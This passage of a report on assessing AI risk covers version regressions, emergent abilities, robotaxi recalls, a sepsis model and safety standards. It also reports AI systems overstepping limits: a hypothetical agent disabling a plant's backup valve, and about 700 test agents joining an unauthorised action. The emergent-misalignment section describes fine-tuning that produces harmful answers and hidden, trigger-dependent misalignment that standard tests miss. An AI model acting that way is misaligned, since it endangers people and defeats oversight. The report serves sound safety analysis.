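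Go has no obvious equivalent of a small change to an input, because the attacker may play any legal move. Tseng and colleagues therefore defined robustness by whether anyone could make the program commit a losing blunder that a person would avoid, how much computation an attacker needs to learn to beat it, and whether the program can overcome its weaknesses by searching further ahead.

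## Measurements of new capabilities and behaviours

KataGo had its weakness for years before anyone exploited it. A new version of a model can also have faults and capabilities that the old version lacked, and both make past failure rates a weaker guide to future ones. If a pump maker changes only the seal, an engineer can still use the old records for the bearings and the motor. Further training can change every weight in a model, so there may be no unchanged part to which the old records still apply.

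### Old failure records and new versions

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tests old and new versions of small open models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, on the same questions. The table covers 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

| Update | Correct answers, old version | Of these, wrong in the new version | Change in accuracy (points) |
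|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) | +2.1 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) | −0.6 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 826 | 234 (28.3%) | +1.8 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 999 | 274 (27.4%) | +8.2 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 880 | 217 (24.7%) | +14.2 |

Qwen3 answered about 63 more of the 3,000 questions correctly than Qwen2.5. It got 365 questions wrong that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, so it must have correctly answered about 428 that Qwen2.5 had got wrong. A list of Qwen2.5's failures would therefore be out of date for nearly 800 questions, although the overall failure rate hardly changed.

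Some of these changes probably occurred because the old version had guessed correctly by luck and the new one did not. Every version got more than half the questions wrong, and new errors were most common on questions the old version had answered with low confidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only 2.6% to 8.1% of correct answers became wrong in four of the updates, but 23.6% did in the Mistral update.

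Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that would warn an operator of a new error. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence was lower for a new error than for a still-correct answer 82% to 85% of the time. But this comparison covers only questions the old version answered correctly, and operators seldom know which those are. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, not much better than chance. No signal worked best on every task.

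Newer versions of AI systems are not consistently safer than older ones. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares old and new versions from nine product families in the same 40 scenarios. The rate of violations fell in five of the new versions and rose in four, but several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), assessors can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow after an update, but claims about the model's outputs need new evidence if the model has changed materially. The operational profile may carry over too, unless people find new uses for a more capable model.

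### Harm from malfunction and harm from competence

A fault tree contains only failures, so it is suited to analysing harm from malfunction. But a system can also do harm by working well, without any component failing. For example, a language model that explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen may answer every question correctly. An agent told to reduce unplanned shutdowns at a plant might raise the temperature at which the shutdown system acts.

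The earlier fault tree for backup cooling gave a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per demand. Suppose an AI agent maintains the plant's control software. The old version of the agent can't write working code for the valve, so the probability that it disables the valve is zero, and the analyst can safely leave that event out of the tree. If a new version can write such code and disables the valve before one demand in 1,000, the plant loses backup cooling on 1.4 × 10⁻³ of demands, three and a half times as often. The old records contain no such event, however many years they cover. The new agent may also make fewer ordinary mistakes, so its log could show fewer errors while the plant becomes more dangerous.

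Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that fault trees and mean times between failures are insufficient for AI systems, which can generate failure paths that the fault tree doesn't include. They compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it runs. The comparison overstates the problem for a model whose weights stay fixed between releases, but it fits better for an agent that writes its own tools or a product whose developer replaces the model every few months.

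### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that extrapolating from smaller models often fails to predict the abilities of larger ones. Assessors may therefore not add new events to the fault tree in time. The paper called an ability emergent if it is absent from smaller models but present in larger ones, and collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3's score stayed near zero while the computation used for training grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply in the version with 13 billion weights.

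In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without a major change of architecture, once it had 540 billion weights.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that pass-or-fail scoring can create the jump. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others. If only a fully correct answer counts, the expected score is q¹⁰, which is also the reliability of ten independent parts in series that each work with probability q.

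| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A steady improvement in accuracy on single digits therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by sudden success. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures, most of the jumps became smooth curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that they accepted some real jumps might exist, and reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once while a small model was training.

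Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of the scoring problem. On six tasks, small models gave gradually more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. But scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be completely right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined two multiple-choice exams and replaced right-or-wrong marks with the probability of the right answer. The improvement still began only when the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a threshold. A forecaster could watch for that threshold, but would first need models that had crossed it to know where it is.

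Most of these studies used one training run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained small models from hundreds of random starting points and tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes, the models formed two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful models grew fairly gradually with size, though a series with one model at each size might show a jump. The two groups remained distinct under continuous scoring. So a jump can reflect a real difference between models, but the size at which it appears is partly random.

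*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar jumps during the training of models with up to 410 million weights. The jumps occurred when a model learned particular attention patterns, which determine how it connects parts of a text.

This randomness makes a negative test result less reassuring. If 30% of training runs at a given size produce a dangerous ability, a developer who finds that one model lacks it may conclude that models of that size are safe. A second run on the same data would still have a 30% chance of producing the ability. Zhao and colleagues used small or partly reset models because repeated large training runs cost too much, so it is unknown how much the largest models vary in this way.

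### When a smooth curve gives warning

A smooth underlying curve helps a risk assessment only if someone measured it beforehand and knows at what level harm begins. Suppose a harmful procedure has ten steps, and a model gets each step right 70% of the time. By the arithmetic in the table above, it completes the procedure in 2.8% of attempts, so a test of 20 attempts has a 56% chance of showing no successes. If the next version gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the procedure in 35% of attempts.

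An assessor who had scored each step could have predicted the increase, but only by testing the right procedure, knowing how many steps it has and assuming that errors on different steps are independent. Someone would also have to decide what success rate is dangerous. A developer that recorded only complete successes would have no warning of the jump, even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about its cause.

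### Steady averages and sudden scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model scored 0.50% at the benchmark's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles.

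Astra also scored 99.9% with another harness, which has OpenAI-designed features for managing the model's working context. The surrounding software can therefore affect a score as much as a new version of the model can, so an assessor has to test the model with the software that people will use. The models in this series differ in much besides size, so their scores can't settle the dispute about scale. But a forecaster who saw 0.50% in March had little reason to expect 62.7% six months later.

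Averages over many tests have been much steadier. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, it estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so this rate implies a score of about 166 in September 2026. Astra scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

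An average can be predictable even when its parts are not, as with the large set of vacuum tubes. Suppose 100 abilities each appear independently at a random moment over four years. Typically about 25, give or take four, will appear in any given year, but nobody can predict which ones. Risk assessors need to know which, because a model that can break into computer networks poses a different risk from one that can solve puzzles. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) likewise describes attempts to extend scaling laws from training loss to particular tasks as much noisier and less reliable.

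### Narrow training and broad changes

Changes to a model can also affect behaviour with no obvious connection to the change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which programming requests were answered with insecure code and the user was not warned. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, its answers included praise of Nazis, dangerous medical advice and suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money.

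The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training had made the model misaligned, or harmful in ways its developers did not intend, across many subjects. The code alone was not the cause, because the effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts.

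Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using 6,000 programming requests and a test of 44 unrelated prompts. Incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also produced it, but correct advice on the same subjects did not. It also arose when they trained models by rewarding wrong answers instead of supplying examples.

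Measured misalignment rates depend heavily on the method. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same set of answers in different ways and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd data. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological answers. A rate of a few per cent may therefore reflect unusual training data more than harmful content.

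Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets. They tested eight behaviours, including deception and discrimination, on prompts outside the subject of the training. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 10% to 55% gives Δ = 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and data sets, Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Δ stayed near zero in models trained on the same prompts with good answers. Both extremes need some caution, because the fine-tuning method left much of the Qwen model unchanged, and Ministral lost nearly seven points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have come from incompetence.

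The overall misalignment rate can also be low even when one behaviour has changed a lot. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies use, but Δ for discrimination was 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

### A possible common cause

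Experiments on models' internal activity suggest that deception, discrimination and dangerous advice can share a cause, although a fault tree would probably list them as separate events. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features in open models. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

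In the study of the persona subspace, blocking a group of such patterns throughout fine-tuning resulted in a misalignment rate of 0.0%, compared with 27.7% without blocking. Adding the patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised its misalignment rate to as much as 45.4%.

These interventions provide stronger evidence than a correlation would. But Domingues and colleagues note that researchers have supported the competing explanations with different models, data and training methods, so the results don't yet show which one is right. If the persona explanation is right, one change in training can raise the rates of several failures at once, and an analyst who treats those failures as independent will underestimate how likely they are to occur together.

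A model's internal activity before fine-tuning may give some warning of misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used it to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers after fine-tuning.

### Repairs that hide the fault

Developers can apparently remove the misalignment quite easily. Wang and colleagues suppressed it with about 200 examples of good behaviour. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each training set was ordinary chat, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

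However, standard questions may miss the misalignment that remains. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with good chat examples, then asked the standard questions with and without an instruction to put the answer in a code template.

| Model | Misaligned, no template, up to 90% insecure code | Misaligned, with template, 20% insecure code | Misaligned, with template, 90% insecure code |
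|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

An ordinary word can trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Further training on good examples didn't reliably remove misalignment. Models trained on insecure code could still give misaligned answers to code-like prompts after training on 10,000 examples of good chat.

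A test without code-like prompts omits the inputs that trigger the fault, though they may be common in use. An assessor who knows that the training data contained insecure code can add such prompts. A company that buys the finished model often can't inspect that data, so it may not know which prompts to add.

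## Failures observed in systems in service

If tests leave out the conditions that trigger a shared fault, people may discover the fault only once the system is in service. Some of the best-documented cases predate modern AI and involve a nuclear plant and a rocket, both of which had backups.

### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were resealing a hole in the wall between a cable room and the Unit 1 reactor building. They held a candle to the temporary seal to check for air leaks, and the seal, which was highly combustible, caught fire. They fought the fire on their side of the wall, apparently without realising that a draught was spreading it on the other side. *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (1975), a bulletin from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to other plants, describes the accident.

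The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, 628 of them related to safety, according to Nuclear Engineering International. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that it damaged the cables of both safety systems and their backups. It disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's. The pumps and valves depended on cables that ran close enough together for one fire to reach them all. The pumps and valves themselves had not worn out and had no design fault in common.

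The operators still cooled both reactors. At Unit 1, they lowered the pressure with relief valves and then supplied water with a condensate booster pump and the control rod drive pumps. These pumps were not part of the emergency cooling systems, so the plant's variety of pumps helped after its formal redundancy had failed.

Engineers knew before the 1975 Browns Ferry fire that redundant cables should be kept apart. NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) dates a regulatory guide on the physical independence of electric systems to February 1974. But the plant's construction permit dated from 1966, according to *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), and regulators had reviewed its operating licence in 1970–72. After the fire, American plants had to separate redundant safety cables and equipment by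 at least 20 feet of clear space or install fire barriers. Distance protects redundant equipment from fire, but it does not make two copies of the same program fail independently.

### Common causes in nuclear records

Most common-cause failures in nuclear plants are much smaller. The industry figure that Bui and colleagues used for emergency diesel generators implies that about one failure event in 72 disables both generators of a pair, while the rest affect only one. This supports treating most hardware failures as independent.

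The remaining 1.4% corresponds to a beta factor of about 2.7%. If each generator fails on one demand in 100, shared causes disable both on about 2.7 demands in 10,000, and independent failures disable both on slightly less than one in 10,000. Shared causes therefore account for nearly three-quarters of the cases in which the plant loses both generators.

A single plant has too few failures for analysts to learn this from its records, so they have to pool data from many plants with different equipment and maintenance.

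The share also depends on what analysts count. The nuclear industry's definition, as Rausand gives it, requires the items to be in a failed state at the same time or within a short interval. In one of Rausand's examples, damp air in a production room makes all the gas detectors more likely to fail, but the failures may be far apart in time. Suppose one detector fails in March and another in May, and an analyst counts a common-cause failure only if both failures fall between the same two inspections. The analyst would count these failures if technicians inspect the detectors once a year, but not if they inspect them every month. Some analysts also count an event in which the shared cause disabled only one item.

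### The first flight of Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. Its two guidance units had failed within a tenth of a second of each other, whereas hardware failures from a shared cause may be weeks apart. In the official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Lions, Lübeck and colleagues (1996) reconstructed the cause from flight data and from the two units, which searchers recovered near the launch pad.

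Each unit measured the rocket's position and movement and calculated its angles and velocities. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup that the main computer would switch to if the active unit failed. The two units had identical hardware and software, and the software was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

The failure began in a function that aligns the unit before launch and has no use after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had needed it during interrupted countdowns. The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, and the program tried to store the result as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value was too large. The program reported an error and, as its specification required, shut down the unit's processor.

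The backup had shut down for the same reason in the previous data cycle, 72 milliseconds earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket veered so sharply that it broke apart.

Every value above the limit triggered the fault, so a small difference between the two units' inputs could at most delay one shutdown.

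The Lions board traced the shutdown rule to a "culture within the Ariane programme of only addressing random hardware failures". Switching off a computer with a broken circuit makes sense because a healthy one can take over, but when the software is at fault, the same rule switches off every computer running it. Both Ariane units were physically healthy, and the board thought they could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude.

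The programmers had found seven variables that might cause this type of error and protected four of them. They believed that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, so they left them unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. Nobody appears to have checked this belief against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

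Ariane 4's good record therefore provided no evidence about this fault, because the inputs that triggered it could not occur on the old trajectory, though they were certain to occur on the new one. The supplier tested the hardware under harsher physical conditions than those expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested the unit with simulated data from the new flight path. According to the board, such a test would have exposed the fault. The board recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

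### Recalls of a whole fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs its driving software on thousands of cars. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The floodwater carried it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

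The car's sensors had worked, but its software responded incorrectly to the water, so a second sensor would not have helped. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, although it described only this one event in its account of the decision.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter freeway work zones and drive through them at speed. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into closed lanes. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the work zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

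Both filings put the share of recalled vehicles with the defect at 100%. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires manufacturers to report how many vehicles might contain a defect and what percentage they estimate "to actually contain" it. If a supplier mixed some cracked bolts with good ones, a carmaker might recall 4,000 cars and estimate that 2% of them, or 80, had a cracked bolt. Waymo's estimate means that every recalled car had the faulty software, but not that every car had entered a work zone or would enter the next one. The figure can also be 100% for a badly designed mechanical part, but copies of the part would still wear or break at different times.

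The dates of the freeway events suggest a common trigger, but the clustering is strong evidence only if the list of events is close to complete. If 13 events were spread at random over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the chance that any day would have seven or more is about one in two million. But Waymo also mentions "other events" without counting them. If there were 100 events in total in that period, the chance would be nearly one in two.

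### Repairs to shared software

A company can also repair shared software quickly. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This changed the operational profile but left the fault in place, so the protection depended on how well Waymo could predict where roads would flood. For the work zones, Waymo changed the software itself. It reported in an amended filing that it started the update on 16 June and that every driverless vehicle had it by 29 June.

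The problem continued after the update. By mid-November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had entered closed work zones in Burlingame on separate occasions, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed another recall over closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

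The June update may have failed to correct the original fault, or the cars may have met a type of closure that it did not cover. In either case, a few months without a reported failure would have been weak evidence that the repair worked. By the 3/p rule given earlier, a claim that the cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes would require about 3,000 representative closures without an error.

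Doubts have also arisen about an update meant to correct how Waymo's cars respond to school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus but set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations, at least five of them after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed. By then, most of the known violations had occurred after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

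These later violations show that the update did not eliminate the behaviour, but they don't prove that it made the cars worse. The fleet was growing, and both the school district and the regulator were watching for violations, so the count could have risen even if each car passed fewer buses illegally.

### Cars stopped by a power cut

An outside event can also stop many cars at once. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that Waymo robotaxis stopped in the streets during power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025. A photograph in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* shows one of the stopped cars on 20 December.

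Stopping is often reasonable when a single self-driving car encounters a situation it can't handle, just as shutting down a single broken guidance computer is. Other drivers can go around the car while it waits for help. But if many cars stop at once, they can block the streets.

Staff who help cars remotely can also become a bottleneck. Suppose a company has 2,000 cars and each needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. About 20 cars will need help at any moment, with a standard deviation of between four and five, so 40 staff will almost always be enough. But if a power cut causes a quarter of the cars to need help at once, those 40 staff will face 500 requests. The company could not foresee this shortage from its records of ordinary days.

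### Crash rates and shared faults

Waymo reports, in figures quoted by BGR, that its cars have 80% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers do, and 91% fewer that cause serious injuries. These figures depend on how closely the human comparison matches the roads and conditions in which Waymo's cars drive.

A fleet can have a low average crash rate even if every car has the same fault. Imagine two fleets that each drive a distance every year over which human drivers would have 100 injury crashes. Fleet A averages 20 independent crashes a year. Fleet B averages 15 independent crashes a year, but its cars also share a fault that a rare condition triggers on one day about every 20 years, causing 100 crashes. This adds an average of five a year, so Fleet B's long-run average is also 20.

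| | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average per year | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Average in a year without the rare condition | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| Average in a year with the rare condition | 100 | 20 | 115 |

In most years, Fleet B appears safer than Fleet A. Even after 14 years, the chance that the rare condition has never occurred is about 49%. In that case, Fleet B's record would show 85% fewer crashes than human drivers, although the true figure is 80%.

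The two fleets are equally good at reducing total injuries, and both are far better than human drivers. If human drivers would replace Fleet B, banning it because of its shared fault would cause many more injuries than it prevented. But the fault still matters to a hospital that might have to treat people injured in 100 crashes in one day, and to anyone who uses a few good years to predict next year's injuries.

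Cars with the same software are more likely than human drivers to make the same choice in the same conditions. Human drivers also make mistakes at the same time, for example on the first icy morning of winter, but they differ in skill, caution and experience, so ice that causes one driver to crash may make another slow down.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that happens to do no damage. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events behind its November recall, so none of them would have raised its crash rate. The same is true of a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

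Conversely, a crash may not reveal a fault. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran into the street from behind a parked SUV. According to Waymo's statement in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), the car had braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Federal investigators opened inquiries, but the crash counts in the statistics whether or not they find a fault in the software.

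### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Medical models can lose accuracy at hospitals where the developer did not test them, much as image classifiers do on new photographs. Epic, a US maker of patient-record software, sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

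Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. They found 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

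Differences between patients may not explain all of this drop. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the two sets of figures partly measure different things. Either way, Epic's figures were a poor guide to how the model would perform for a doctor who relies on its alerts.

In a 2023 research letter, Lyons and colleagues found that the model's accuracy also varied among nine hospitals in one network. By then Epic had revised the model. The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic was advising hospitals to train the new version on their own data before using it. Training on local data may make the model fit a hospital's patients better, and hospitals are less likely to share every error if their models have different weights. But these differences also make results from one hospital weaker evidence about another.

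### Exposure and missing cases

AI agents can also fail in large numbers at once. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test in July had joined the same unauthorised action. An incident like this, or like those at Browns Ferry and in San Francisco, proves that a joint failure is possible. To estimate how often such failures happen, an engineer also needs to know the exposure, which is the number of times the systems met similar conditions.

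The exposure is often unknown. In its statement on the May recall, Waymo said that it provided over half a million trips a week. At that rate, it would have provided about 2.7 million trips in the 38 days in which the 13 freeway events occurred, or one event per 210,000 trips. But most trips probably passed no closed freeway lane, and the estimated rate depends heavily on how many did.

| Share of trips that met a closed freeway lane | Number of trips | Share of these with an event |
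|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,700 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 270 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 27 | 48% |

The software might therefore have handled nearly all closures correctly or failed at nearly half of them, and the number of trips doesn't show which.

Records also leave out cases. WSOC-TV reports that another empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water in San Antonio on 4 April, 16 days before the event that led to the recall. Waymo's filing does not list this incident, perhaps because the recall covers only faster roads. A count of flood failures based on the filing would therefore miss it.

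News reports have a different bias, because joint failures, in which many copies of a system fail together, attract more attention than single ones. Suppose a type of system has 1,000 single failures and ten joint ones. If journalists cover 1% of the single failures and all the joint ones, they will report ten of each. A reader might conclude that half of all failures are joint, when the true share is about 1%.

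Wong and colleagues were able to avoid both problems because the hospital had a record of every stay, including those in which the model raised no alert and the patient stayed well. A robotaxi company could do something similar by logging every closed lane, flooded road and stopped school bus its cars encounter, whether or not they respond correctly.

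## How standards and engineers propose to assess AI

A log of every closed lane shows how well a robotaxi has done since it entered service. Before it enters service, an assessor has to judge whether it is safe enough, usually by following a standard. Safety engineers disagree about how to do this for a trained model. Their proposals rest mainly on professional judgement and have had little testing so far.

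### Where a trained model does not fit

The general standard, IEC 61508, has been adapted for particular industries, such as cars (ISO 26262) and railway signalling (IEC 62425). Under these standards, software developers write down what each safety function must do, design the program to match, and test each part against its requirement. According to Schäbe's summary, requirements under ISO 26262 must be unambiguous, complete, consistent and verifiable, among other things, and IEC 61508 calls for a separate definition of each safety function.

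The requirement "Close the valve when the pressure passes 10 bar" meets these criteria, but "Brake when there is a pedestrian ahead" does not if the program has to work from pixel values, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that the training examples take the place of a written specification. They are always incomplete as a specification, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser reading.

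The development methods in the standards don't fit AI well either. They are meant to control what a program does by controlling how people design it. But as Khlaaf puts it, the design of a model determines only how it learns, not what it learns. A developer could follow every coding rule and still produce a system like the one the National Academies describe, which was supposed to tell bears from dogs but relied on the snow in the background. The rules still matter for the ordinary software around the model. Khlaaf cites a case in which a coding error produced a value that was not a number and caused uncontrolled acceleration.

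A table of software methods in IEC 61508 marks artificial intelligence as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that this entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a running control system, which would make the system unpredictable, and that it does not apply to a model that is simply part of the controller. This reading is reasonable, but it leaves the designer of such a model with little guidance.

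Ordinary safety engineering also has gaps. Schäbe, writing about hardware, notes that no proof exists that the recommended measures against systematic failures are sufficient. Committees compiled them from experience, and their lists differ. For example, IEC 61508 requires burn-in, a trial run that weeds out parts likely to fail early, for SIL 3 and SIL 4, while the railway and aviation standards that Schäbe checked don't mention it. Still, ordinary software has decades of use under such rules, which trained models lack.

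### When nothing malfunctions

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, which the older standards largely leave out. A car's camera and software may work as designed, yet the car may meet a situation beyond its abilities, or a driver may misuse it in a foreseeable way. The standard calls its subject the safety of the intended functionality. The Waymo car that drove into floodwater is an example, because its sensors had detected the water.

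Khlaaf similarly distinguishes system requirements from safety requirements for AI in general. A system requirement might be that a self-driving car moves into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement might be that it does not cross a lane boundary if that would force any other road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car can meet the first requirement every time and still cause accidents. Khlaaf therefore objects when AI developers treat alignment, meaning that a model does what people intend, as the same thing as safety.

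This approach suits trained models better than a search for broken parts does. But an assessor still has to think of the dangerous situations, so the assumption that the list of failure modes is complete is just as weak.

Two more recent documents deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. They are not enough for the second, but developers can achieve the same properties with other methods, such as additional testing. No such methods are available for the third. The document is a technical report, so it offers only guidance, but its committee has begun work on a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a provisional specification, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. Anyone certifying a learned safety function under IEC 61508 in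 late 2026 still has to use the 2010 edition.

### Average accuracy and rare conditions

The National Academies' committee thinks that machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures, and that their practitioners rarely talk to each other. As an example, it compares an error rate of 5%, which is excellent on the ImageNet photographs, with the failure rate below 10⁻⁹ expected of critical subsystems.

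The gap is real, but these two numbers do not measure it. The 5% is the share of single photographs that the model gets wrong, and many of those errors would be harmless on a road, whereas 10⁻⁹ is normally a rate of dangerous failures per hour. A car also takes many pictures of the same pedestrian. If the errors were independent, a model with a 5% error rate would miss a pedestrian in five successive pictures about three times in ten million. But a pedestrian half hidden behind a van looks much the same in all five, so the true figure could be far higher. Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ even for conventional software.

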